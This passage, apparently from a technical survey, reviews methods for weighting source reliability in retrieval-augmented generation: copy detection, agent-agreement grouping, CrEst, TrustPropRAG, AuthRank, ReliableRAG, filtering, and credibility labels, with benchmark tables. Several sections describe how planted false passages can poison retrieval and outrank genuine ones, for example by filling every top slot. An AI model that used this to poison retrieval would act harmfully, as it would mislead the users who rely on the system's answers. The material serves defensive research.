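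Repeating the estimate can correct an early mistake. If the three share a wrong answer on only one question, that answer wins the first round. But A and B score 3/4 and the others 1/2, so the weights become 2.75 and 1.5, and the right answer wins the second round by 5.5 to 4.5. With two shared errors, the first round already favors the wrong side, and the second round widens the gap.

| Questions on which C, D and E share a wrong answer | Final score of A and B | Final score of C, D and E |
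|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 |

RA-RAG's simulated benchmark is near the top of this table. Hwang and colleagues wrote nine wrong answers for each question, and each unreliable source picked one at random, so three such sources give the same wrong answer on only about one question in 81. RA-RAG's good benchmark results, which a later section covers, therefore come from sources that rarely make the same mistake.

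### Detecting copied errors

Real sources do repeat one another. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues cite the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as a false report that spread this way. Dong and colleagues (2009) illustrate the problem with five sources that list the employers of five database researchers. Only one source, S1, lists every employer correctly. Two others, S4 and S5, copied from S3 and introduced some errors.

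| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| S2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| S3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| S4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| S5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

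A majority vote gets three of the five wrong. TruthFinder does too, since it accepts everything S3 says.

Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared truths. Suppose each source has an error rate of 0.2, there are ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent sources give the same false answer with probability 0.2²/10, or 0.004. If one copies from the other, the probability is about 0.16, or 40 times as high. Copying makes a shared true answer only 1.2 times as likely, because accurate sources often agree without copying. Each disagreement divides the odds of copying by five.

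The algorithm then discounts the votes of probable copiers. For example, if three sources give the same answer, and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, and copiers copy 80% of the time, the three count as 2.08 votes. The exact sum runs over every possible pattern of copying, which soon becomes too slow as the number of sources grows, so the algorithm uses an approximation, which gives 2.14 in this example.

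In the example, this discount alone corrects the answers for Dewitt and Halevy but not for Carey. Adding source accuracy corrects the answer for Carey in the fourth round. After 11 rounds, the estimated accuracies are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, and the true ones are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

However, the method uses its own vote to identify which shared answers are false, so a large enough group of copiers can make its errors look true. Dong and colleagues reduce this risk, but do not eliminate it, by estimating copying before the first vote. Comparing every pair of sources also takes a lot of computation. Dong and colleagues (2015) left copy detection out of the Google system because nobody had made it work for billions of sources.

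### Discounting groups that agree too much

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, avoids the circularity by finding groups without considering which answers are true. The sources are 13 language-model agents, built on five base models, that answer multiple-choice questions. Agents that share a base model resemble websites that share a news agency, although the study doesn't involve retrieval.

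On 160 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the six agents built on Llama 3.2 were the weakest, with accuracies from 0.43 to 0.49. Majority vote scored 0.624, but Dawid and Skene's method scored only 0.500. It gave the Llama group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions and ranked the agents in roughly the opposite order to their true accuracy (Spearman correlation −0.62). The hand calculation's inverted case therefore also occurs with real answers. The methods from 2009 also scored below majority vote, at 0.530 for ACCU and 0.570 for the version that models only copying.

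Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, gives each member of a group of k agents a weight of 1/k, so the group has about one vote in total. It groups agents either by base model or by how often they give the same answer, right or wrong. The algorithm then passes messages between agents and questions. It is named after belief propagation, which also passes messages, but it uses a related approximation called mean-field variational inference. Messages to the questions contain the agents' weighted votes, and messages back to the agents contain estimates of how likely their answers are to be right. The first pass is a weighted vote, and later passes add reliability estimates.

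BP-TD scored 0.716 with either kind of group, without learning from any correct answers. With groups based on answers, it ranked the agents almost perfectly (0.94). On 10,000 questions, with groups defined by base model, its gain over majority vote was smaller (0.707 against 0.674).

BP-TD usually loses to majority vote when the largest group of agents is also the most accurate. Berti-Equille tested many smaller, random pools of agents on MMLU, with agents grouped by base model. BP-TD beat majority vote in 98% of pools where the largest group was weaker than the rest, but lost in 84% of those where it was the most accurate. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the strongest agent raised majority vote's score from 0.612 to 0.808, while BP-TD stayed at about 0.71 because it counted the copies as one voter. Berti-Equille tried two statistics for distinguishing these cases without labels, and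 neither worked.

In the five-source case, a builder who knows that C, D and E republish one agency's text can give each a third of a vote, so A and B win two to one. But a system that infers groups from agreement will also group A and B, since they agree on everything, and the vote is then one to one. Agreement alone can't distinguish two honest sources from two copies, so the system also needs ownership and syndication records or some checked answers.

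With 20 labelled MMLU questions, choosing the most accurate agent scored 0.805, against 0.711 for BP-TD. A RAG system can't just choose the most accurate source, because one website rarely covers every question. But a builder who can check 20 answers per major source by hand would probably learn more from doing so than from a better voting formula.

### CrEst: agreement within one set of passages

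All of these methods need a record of each source over many questions. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each passage using only the other passages retrieved for the same question. It assumes that credible passages have embeddings close to that of an ideal true passage, which is never observed. This is a form of weak supervision, which combines several unreliable signals, here the passages themselves, instead of using human labels.

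Write δᵢⱼ for the average squared distance between the embeddings of passages i and j. The model implies that δᵢⱼ equals the squared distance from i to the ideal passage plus the squared distance from j to it. Any three passages give three such equations, and solving them gives

distance of i from the ideal passage = ½(δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ).

A passage's credibility score is one divided by its distance from the ideal. For example, two passages about Röntgen might be 0.2 apart and each 0.6 from a passage about Einstein. The Röntgen passages are then 0.1 from the ideal and score 10, while the Einstein passage is 0.5 from it and scores 2.

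But embeddings measure similar wording and subject as well as agreement. In the Nobel example from the first section, "The first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Wilhelm Röntgen" is worded more like the false sentence about Einstein than like the true one about 1901 and X-rays. Suppose the first Röntgen passage is 0.2 from the Einstein passage and 0.4 from the second Röntgen passage, and the Einstein passage is 0.5 from the second Röntgen passage. The scores are then 20 for the first Röntgen passage, 6.7 for the Einstein passage and 2.9 for the second Röntgen passage, so the false passage scores higher than a true one.

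CrEst uses several embedding models because a single one can be noisy, and it applies the scores in two ways. The prompt version asks the question once per embedding model, with the passages labelled according to that model's scores, then uses the same formula to pick the output most similar to the others. The attention version averages each passage's scores, multiplies the passage's attention by that average, and rescales so total attention stays the same.

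Adila and colleagues compared both with plain RAG and with InstructRAG, which has the model reason about each passage's relevance before answering. The figures below are averages over four question sets (HotpotQA, PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA). An output counts as correct if it contains the answer.

| Model | Plain RAG | InstructRAG | CrEst, prompt | CrEst, attention | CrEst attention + InstructRAG |
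|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.3% | 59.8% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 76.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 57.9% | 72.8% | 65.6% | 62.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 44.2% | 42.0% | 61.5% | 49.1% | 41.3% |

On its own, the attention version adds two to five points. The prompt version adds more, but it scored below InstructRAG on all four datasets with Mistral Nemo, and on HotpotQA Gemma scored lower with it than with plain RAG (22.6% against 26.6%). Combining CrEst with InstructRAG gave the best averages for the two Mistral models and the worst for Gemma. On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, the prompt version raised Gemma's correctness from 26.2 to 58.6 but lowered its citation score from 23.4 to 15.7.

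Some of the prompt version's gain may be unrelated to credibility. Asking the model several times and keeping the most typical output often helps by itself, and the main comparison doesn't include a version that does this without the scores. The passages are also mostly ordinary search results, which are more often irrelevant than false.

A separate test on PopQA added falsehoods by replacing the correct answer with another word of the same kind in 20% to 80% of the passages. The prompt version held up slightly better than InstructRAG on the Mistral models and much better on Gemma. As the share of altered passages grew, their distances from one another became similar to those among the true passages, and the scores became uninformative. Adila and colleagues say the method fails when most passages are unreliable, and cite a 2016 study to argue that this is rare. That may be true of ordinary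 search, but someone can create such a majority by planting several similar false passages.

### TrustPropRAG: spreading a few human ratings

*ClaimTrust* (2025) scored passages by spreading trust through the relations between them. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) also does this, but its system, TrustPropRAG, starts from human ratings of some of the passages. These ratings add outside information that agreement alone lacks.

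The system links passages in a graph. Two passages from the same source get a supporting link. A language-inference model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, adds further supporting and contradicting links, each with a confidence cᵢⱼ. The system then chooses trust scores t between 0 and 1 that minimise the sum of

- cᵢⱼ(tᵢ − tⱼ)² for each supporting link,
- cᵢⱼ(tᵢ + tⱼ − 1)² for each contradicting link, and
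- (tᵢ − yᵢ)² for each rated passage, where yᵢ is near 1 for a good rating and near 0 for a bad one.

Suppose passages A and B come from the same site and passage C contradicts B. Without ratings, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for A, B and C give a total penalty of zero, and so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The links alone therefore can't show which passages are right. One good rating on A with a target of 0.95 resolves this, giving A and B 0.95 and C 0.05, although nobody rated B or C.

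For each question, TrustPropRAG ranks passages by 0.6 times trust plus 0.4 times relevance, keeps the top five, and shows the model each one's trust score. Li and Chen tested it on 300 questions from each of three sets, adding false passages for half of the questions and simulating ratings for 30% of the passages. Its exact-match score was 0.03 to 0.11 higher than that of the best competing method. GPT-5 scored 0.62 on Natural Questions, up from 0.43 with plain RAG, and 0.85 on TriviaQA, up from 0.53, so newer models gained as much as older ones.

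A breakdown with GPT-4o-mini on two of the sets shows where the gain comes from:

| Version | Exact match | True passages among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0.31 | 51% |
| Ratings applied only to the rated passages | 0.36 | 62% |
| Ratings spread through the language-inference links | 0.44 | 79% |
| Ratings also spread through source links | 0.49 | 92% |

The third row is the safer guide. These two sets have no information about sources, so Li and Chen invented source groups and put true and false passages in separate ones. A single rating then shows whether every passage in a group is true, which wouldn't happen with a newspaper that is right nine times in ten.

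The ratings were also derived from the true labels, sometimes with deliberate errors. On one of the sets, rating 10% of passages gave most of the benefit, and the system still beat the version without ratings when 40% of the ratings were wrong. But those errors were random, whereas real users who share a misconception would all make the same mistake, and the graph would spread it.

Building the graph took 10 to 18 minutes for about 1,000 passages, because the language-inference model compared every pair. At the slower rate, 100,000 passages would take about four months. Anyone building a graph from a large collection would have to limit comparisons to passages on similar subjects.

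### Letting a language model resolve the conflicts

A builder could show a language model every source's answer instead of using the algorithms. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, tried this on three standard truth-discovery datasets, which cover book authors as listed by 894 sellers, film directors from 15 websites, and flight times from 38 sources. They compared it with four classical methods, including majority vote and a vote weighted by estimated reliability. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of right values that are returned.

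| Dataset | Best classical method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.696 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.798 |
| Films | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.739 | 0.804 |
| Flights | 0.821 | 0.912 | 0.812 | 0.336 |

GPT-4o-mini beat the best classical method on all three datasets, but each of its scores is the best of 16 prompts, and that selection alone could explain its 0.02 lead on films. It did not seem to be recalling flight timetables, since its best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905 when the researchers replaced the flight numbers with meaningless codes.

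A large part of the language model's advantage probably comes from recognizing equivalent values rather than from judging sources. The flight sources write the same time in different formats, which the classical methods treat as different answers. RA-RAG handles this by grouping equivalent answers before it votes. The language model also returns only a value for each item, so it can't apply what it infers about a source to the next question, whereas the classical methods produce reusable reliability estimates.

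Results varied a lot with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Prompts that used general terms such as "entity" and "source" in place of "book" and "seller" scored between 0.38 and 0.53 on books, well below the best classical method. The larger models were tested only with the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4o-mini. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned only 22% of the correct values on flights. Builders should therefore test the exact combination of model and prompt they plan to use.

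## Filtering and reranking passages by reliability

The easiest way to use a credibility score is to choose which passages the language model reads. How much this helps depends on the score. In the test by Yao and colleagues described earlier, filtering by authority helped all five models, but filtering by relevance hurt four of them.

### Allow-lists

An allow-list limits the system to passages from a fixed list of sources, and the retrieval code has to enforce it. Einarsson and colleagues tested the weaker alternative of putting a list of trusted domains in the prompt and asking the model to prefer them. The Icelandic service answered 287 questions by web search, once with the list and once without. Listed domains received 12% of the citations without the list and only 21% with it.

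Small technical details had as much effect as the list. The original service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, in its 287 web-search answers. The test, run a few days apart, used the same model and questions but collected citations in a structured format. In the test, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it.

The strictest allow-list contains a single publisher, as in the Icelandic service's other mode, which searched only its own archive of about 670 expert-written articles on the EU. Reviewers judged that 48.5% of the archive answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of the web search answers. Of the 179 questions they reviewed in both modes, 82 were answered only by web search and 8 only by the archive. The archive did worst on questions about positions in the current debate, where 59% of its answers fell short, because its articles stop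 in 2013.

Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the archive publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from web search. Factual accuracy was 89% for the archive and 85% for web search, a difference too small to show which was more accurate. The comparison may favor the archive, since the questions it could answer were probably not a random sample.

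An allow-list also gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which Einarsson and colleagues consider an uncomfortable position for a public body. Listing whole domains can also be too coarse. Reviewers called several pages on the news portal Vísir untrustworthy, all of them opinion pieces by members of the public, which the site keeps apart from its news. A domain-level list has to either admit those pieces or exclude the newsroom's reporting along with them. Even a careful list fails if an attacker can make a passage carry a listed publisher's name, which a later section covers.

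### Score thresholds

A threshold admits any source with a high enough score, so sources don't have to be picked individually. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) checks the sites in Google's top ten results against Media Bias/Fact Check. It keeps sites that rate "mostly factual" or better and whose political rating is "least biased", "left-center", "right-center" or "pro-science". This excludes outlets with a high factual rating and a plain "left" or "right" label, although a political slant does not make their facts wrong. For unrated sites, the system considers the domain ending, the site's publication history and, for scientific claims, whether the source appears in citation databases. It then reads the full text of only the top-ranked credible source for each search, so one bad rating can change all the evidence from that search.

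Pan and colleagues tested a system that drops every passage with a "low" credibility label. The table shows the exact match scores of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no training on credibility labels. The last three rows show scores on multi-step questions, which need facts from several passages.

| Questions | Plain retrieval | Reranked by relevance | Labels in the prompt | Low-credibility passages dropped |
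|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated news | 0.598 | 0.741 | 0.679 | 0.800 |
| Polluted news | 0.204 | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.223 |
| HotpotQA | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.274 | 0.366 |
| 2WikiMHQA | 0.270 | 0.334 | 0.268 | 0.288 |
| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.146 |

Dropping low-credibility passages worked best on outdated news, where all seven models without credibility training did better with dropping than with credibility labels. The labels there depend partly on publication dates, which are easy to get right.

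In the polluted-news test, three quarters of the passages were forgeries, but the sources had ideal credibility levels, so dropping the low-credibility passages should have left only the genuine article. Yet the model scored 0.223 on four-option questions, slightly worse than guessing. Six of the seven models did worse with low-credibility passages dropped than with credibility labels.

The scoring rule from the earlier section may explain this. A passage's label is the lower of its relevance level and its source level, so a genuine article that matches the question poorly also gets a "low" label. A language model wrote the forgeries from the question and a wrong option, so they probably matched the question better than the real news did. The filter would then remove the genuine article along with the forgeries and leave the model with nothing to read. With labels in the prompt instead, the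 model can still read the genuine article even when its label is wrong.

Filtering is especially likely to remove needed evidence when a question takes several steps. If a filter keeps each true passage with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it keeps all the evidence for a two-passage question 81% of the time and for a four-passage question 66% of the time. ChatGPT scored lower with dropping than with labels on all three multi-step sets, and lower than with plain retrieval on two of them. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved with dropping on all three, perhaps because having less to read helped this weaker model more than losing evidence hurt it.

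Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping and labeling passages is better than dropping them. But their main comparison is between their own specially trained model and models that lack that training and drop passages. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, dropping passages beat labeling them on five of the benchmark's seven question sets. The experiment supports labeling when the model is trained for it, or when filtering by score is likely to remove good evidence. CrAM's experiments also include a version that excludes passages, which the section on attention weights covers.

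### A reliability term in the ranking

Instead of a hard cut-off, a system can combine relevance and reliability into one score and keep the top passages. The simplest combination is a weighted average:

score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × reliability

Suppose passage A has a relevance of 0.82 and a reliability of 0.2, while passage B has a relevance of 0.74 and a reliability of 0.9. If reliability has weight w and relevance has weight 1 − w, A scores 0.82 − 0.62w and B scores 0.74 + 0.16w, so B ranks first when w is above 0.08/0.78, or about 0.10. Such a small weight is enough because the passages differ by only 0.08 in relevance but by 0.7 in reliability. Small differences in relevance are likely to be common, since a retriever selects passages for relevance and those it returns tend to have similar scores.

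Passage C in the next table comes from an excellent source but is barely on topic. The last column multiplies the two numbers instead.

| Passage | Relevance | Reliability | w = 0.05 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

At TrustPropRAG's weight of 0.6, C ranks above A. That does no harm if A is false, but if A is an accurate report on an obscure site, the system has replaced it with reputable text that doesn't answer the question. Multiplying has the same effect here, although it would push a passage with almost no relevance to the bottom whatever its source.

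Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon use the product:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here sim is the similarity between question q and passage d, and λ(s) is a fixed number for the passage's source type s. An earlier section gave the highest and lowest values of λ(s), 0.95 and 0.30. Between them, government sources get 0.90, established news 0.75, organisations' reports 0.70, blogs 0.50, user-generated text 0.40 and sources of unknown type 0.35. The system retrieves 15 passages by similarity, reorders them and keeps five. Retrieving more than five allows the reordering to change which passages the model reads.

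The experiments used 120 health passages and ten questions. In the adversarial test, ten of the passages made false medical claims in text that closely matched the questions. The parameter test varied the gap between the highest and lowest λ on four of the questions.

| Test | Measure, among the top five passages | Similarity only | With λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | On-topic passages | 48% | 72% |
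| Adversarial | Planted false passages | 32% | 28% |
| Parameters, gap of 0.25 | On-topic passages | 50% | 55% |
| Parameters, gap of 0.65 (the default) | On-topic passages | 50% | 80% |
| Parameters, gap of 0.89 | On-topic passages | 50% | 80% |

The standard result needs careful interpretation. The researchers defined a relevant passage by its topic, regardless of its source, so it is odd that knowing the source type makes a search much better at finding relevant passages. The on-topic passages in this small collection probably came mostly from source types with a high λ, which wouldn't hold for the open web. The parameter test has the same weakness, and with four questions its smallest gain is a single passage.

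The adversarial test is closer to the method's purpose, and it showed only a small effect. Across the ten questions, planted passages filled 16 of the 50 places without λ and 14 with it. Results improved on four questions, stayed the same on four and got worse on two. A planted passage had a λ of at most 0.40, so a peer-reviewed passage could outrank it with less than half the similarity. Where planted passages remained, the 15 candidates probably included few reputable passages.

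Even this result depends on the generous assumption that source-type metadata identifies the bad passages. Every planted passage was labeled "AI-generated" or "user-generated". Few websites would apply those labels to their own misinformation, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon say that a harder test would use missing or false labels. A missing label can also lower a good passage's score. A peer-reviewed study drops from 0.95 to 0.35 when its source type is unknown, which puts it below an anonymous forum post.

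Their optional smoothing step could make matters worse. It multiplies the similarity of each of a passage's three nearest neighbours by that neighbour's λ, then adds a tenth of the total to the passage's own λ. If an AI-generated forgery has three peer-reviewed neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.9, its λ rises from 0.30 to about 0.56, above that of an ordinary blog. A peer-reviewed passage can rise only from 0.95 to the cap of 1.00. Forgeries that closely imitate good sources would gain the most. In the experiment, the smoothed version did at least as well as the plain one on most questions, but the researchers describe the effect as marginal.

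Fixed reliability scores also don't change when a source makes mistakes. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates each source's reliability score from user feedback and uses it to adjust the reranking. Feedback can change the wrong source's score, because language models sometimes answer without using the retrieved passages. The system therefore checks whether the passages support the answer. If they don't, it lowers a separate usefulness score and keeps the source's reliability score the same.

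### AuthRank: relevance first, then authority

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the relevance and authority scores separate, because a weighted sum lets authoritative passages push out more relevant ones. It first retrieves twice as many passages as it needs by relevance alone, then keeps the most authoritative half. Passage C would not get past the first step as long as the collection held enough relevant passages.

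They designed AuthRank for cyber threat intelligence, meaning reports about hacking groups, malicious websites and similar threats. Much of this material comes from public feeds, where attackers can post false reports in the usual style. A new threat also leaves little older material to check a report against. AuthRank therefore ignores how a report sounds and scores its place in the collection:

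1. A language model compares each pair of sufficiently similar reports and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one. The rating becomes the weight of a link from the later report to the earlier one.
2. PageRank, applied to these links, gives each report an authority score.
3. The score falls by one percentage point for each month past a set age.
4. The system adds the average score of the author's other reports and rescales the totals to between 0 and 1.

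In the main test, the researchers planted one to five false passages for each question in MS MARCO, a set of search questions. AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The data did not include authors or dates, so this gain came from the links alone. The attackers did not know that the authority score existed.

Two small demonstrations used about 300 excerpts on hacking groups. In one, the researchers planted ten false excerpts for each of five questions. For the question of which country the group CozyBear was affiliated with, the planted excerpts named China. The best of these had an authority of 0.31, while the Wikipedia excerpt had 0.92, and the system correctly answered Russia. It answered four of the five questions correctly. On the fifth, the relevance step returned only planted excerpts, so the system had nothing better to promote and declined to answer. An attacker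 who plants enough close matches can fill every place before the system considers authority.

In the other demonstration, an attacker who planned to spread malware through a web domain first published a blog post calling the domain harmless. Without AuthRank, the system repeated this claim. When AuthRank was used, it gave the post an authority of only 0.05, and the system answered that it didn't know.

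An honest researcher who was the first to report that domain as malicious would have the same problem, because no later reports would build on theirs yet and, if they were new, they would have no earlier reports to draw authority from. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this is a drawback in a field where first disclosures matter most, and that they did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses genuine new reports. Until someone measures this, it is safer to use AuthRank to attach warnings to passages than to drop them.

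### ReliableRAG: choosing facts instead of passages

A filter on passages has to keep or drop a passage's true and false statements together. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by choosing among single facts, the triples mentioned in the first section. One of their test questions asks which cartoon character, created in 1934, a handshake deal between Leo Harris and Walt Disney allowed the University of Oregon to use. One true passage describes the deal, another gives the date, and a planted passage claims that the character was Mickey Mouse. ReliableRAG works as follows:

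1. Before the question arrives, a language model extracts triples from every passage.
2. Another model rates each triple from 0 to 10, using its own knowledge to judge whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is true.
3. When the question arrives, the system ranks the triples by α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility and shortlists the best. The top one here is the triple about Harris's deal over Donald Duck.
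4. A model picks a triple from the shortlist. The system adds it to the question and ranks the remaining triples again, which brings up Donald Duck's creation in 1934. The model stops when it has enough facts, and the system keeps several of the most probable chains.
5. The answering model receives either the chosen triples as short text or the passages they came from.

The best α was 0.4, which gave credibility a weight of 0.6. Lower values blocked more misinformation but discarded too much useful material. This α was chosen using ideal credibility scores, and a system with less accurate scores would probably do better with more weight on relevance.

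The next table gives exact match scores for Llama3-8B on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-step sets. Every row except the first has one false passage per question.

| Method | Credibility scores | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, no false passage | None | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Plain RAG | None | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Scores in the prompt | Estimated | 38.5% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
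| Scores in the prompt, plus a threshold | Estimated | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG, triples | Estimated | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, source passages | Estimated | 32.3% | 23.6% | 17.6% |
| ReliableRAG, triples | Ideal | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| ReliableRAG, source passages | Ideal | 55.1% | 43.7% | 30.9% |

With estimated scores, ReliableRAG's triples beat the simple threshold by 1.7 to 6.5 points. Ideal scores added another 10 to 16 points, so score accuracy matters more than the selection method. Returning to the source passages worked well with ideal scores but lost its advantage with estimated ones, probably because one wrongly trusted triple brings its whole false passage back into the prompt.

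Adding the cut-off barely changed the results, which were identical on two of the three question sets. The cut-off was probably so low that it rarely removed a passage, so the threshold row is weak evidence about whether thresholds help.

Some tests with ideal scores measured the parts of the method separately. Ranking triples by relevance alone lowered performance by 12 to 16 points, so much of the method's performance depends on credibility. On HotPotQA, applying the same formula to whole passages gave 47.9%, and giving the model the 20 best triples without building chains gave 47.5%, so the method's advantage over whole passages there came from the chains. On the other two sets, the 20 triples beat whole passages by about 6.5 points even without chains.

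Single facts are also harder to score than passages. Jiang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for passages and 0.67 for triples. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since the test seems to count every triple from a planted passage as bad, including the true ones. But a triple also lacks the surrounding text that could help a model judge it, so the model must rely on its own knowledge.

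### Recognising over-filtering

Filtering too hard rarely produces an error message, and the earliest sign is a low share of passages getting through. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, more than 86% of links passed the Media Bias/Fact Check filter on two sets of claims. On the third, HoVer, whose claims need evidence from several pages, only 9.6% passed for two-step claims and 15.8% for three-step claims. With ten search results per query, a 9.6% pass rate leaves about one page. The rules were the same for all three sets, so a threshold that seems sensible for one kind of question can remove nearly everything for another.

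Another sign is a rise in refusals. In the Icelandic service, 70% of the archive answers included a statement that the archive did not have enough information, compared with about 1% of the web-search answers. Einarsson and colleagues argue that an honest refusal is close to what a public service should want, and the remedy is to add articles, not to let the model make up answers. A model that answers from memory when the filter removes every passage is more dangerous, because its answers look normal.

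Builders can also set the filter to keep doubtful passages. The filtering prompt in *FAIR-RAG* (2025) includes the instruction "When in doubt, KEEP the document." Under this prompt, a passage about the right person counts as useful even if it lacks the fact in question, because another passage may supply that fact. The prompt is for filtering by relevance, and applying the same rule to credibility would let more false passages through.

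To check whether the filter is dropping good passages, a builder can run the same questions with it on and off, then read a sample of the dropped passages for the questions where the answer changed. Refusals and pass rates don't show this. The sample should include passages from small and new sources, since a low default score affects them most.

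## Showing source labels and credibility scores to the model

A builder can avoid filtering out needed evidence by keeping every passage in the prompt and labeling each with its credibility. The answer then depends on how the model responds to those labels.

### What to write beside a passage

Pan and colleagues begin each passage with a phrase such as "High credibility of text:" or "Low credibility of text:". In that format, two passages from the Nobel example would read:

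- High credibility of text: The first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Wilhelm Röntgen.
- Low credibility of text: Albert Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on light.

A prompt could show credibility as a number instead of a word. Models without credibility training mostly did worse with scores from 0 to 9 than with three levels. The table shows the change in exact match, in points, when these scores replaced the three levels.

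| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMHQA | MuSiQue | Outdated news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −3.1 | −4.2 | +5.4 | −1.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | −7.0 | +1.8 | +2.3 | −1.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | −9.1 | +8.8 | −0.6 | −3.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | −1.9 | −5.4 | −1.4 | −2.1 |

The average loss from using finer scores instead of three levels is only 1.4 points, on sets of 321 to 500 questions. The largest gain, LLaMA-2-7B's rise from 17.6% to 26.4% on 2WikiMHQA, only undid part of the harm caused by the three levels, since the model scored 31.2% with no labels. Pan and colleagues suggest that finer scores need both a more accurate scorer and a model that can distinguish between neighbouring scores.

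The label can also give the publisher's name instead of a rating. The model then has to recognize the publisher and assess its credibility itself, rather than only apply an assessment the builder has already made.

Finally, the prompt can include instructions for using the labels. Pan and colleagues used a vague instruction. It described credibility as the "relevance and accuracy" of a passage and added, "Your answer needs to combine multiple passages and their credibility," but didn't specify which passage the model should follow when two disagree.

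### Results with the models of 2023

Pan and colleagues' label experiments are now mostly of historical interest. The table shows results from the previous section's polluted-news test, on which guessing would score 0.25.

| Model | Plain | Labels | Reranked, no labels | Labels and a reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.231 | 0.408 | 0.427 | 0.450 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.229 | 0.279 | 0.275 | 0.392 |
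| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.204 | 0.315 | 0.373 | 0.394 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.308 | 0.273 |

Labels helped all four models, but three of them improved more when the passages were ordered by relevance without labels. The researchers attribute this to models being sensitive to the order of passages.

The reasoning prompt told the models to analyse the content and credibility of each passage, and it beat labels alone every time. With it, ChatGPT scored about as well as one of the models the researchers had trained for the task (0.442). Much of the weak response to labels may therefore have come from the instruction rather than the labels.

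Forgeries also seem to have had more influence when they made up a larger share of the passages. Although forgeries were labeled "low" in every case, ChatGPT scored 0.604 when half of the passages were forged, 0.588 when two thirds were, and 0.408 when three quarters were.

### Which sources models favour

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separated the effect of the source from that of the text. It tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each of the 7,440 conflicts consisted of two tables that described the same fictional person, building or event but differed in one value, such as a birth date. Only the source could help a model choose between them.

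The sources were fictional too, so that no model could know their record. They included government offices ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each letter. Their measure of preference is

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 52% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 75% when A comes from a registry and B from a social media account, the source preference is 23 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for the value itself. Running every pair in both orders controls for any preference for the first or second table.

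Overall, the models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. The order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompt and when they added a "Can't be answered" option. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference for larger circulation disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to a large number.

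All the models also preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". This preference weakened when the researchers left the unsourced table's header blank. Labeling a passage "source unknown" therefore probably lowers its influence.

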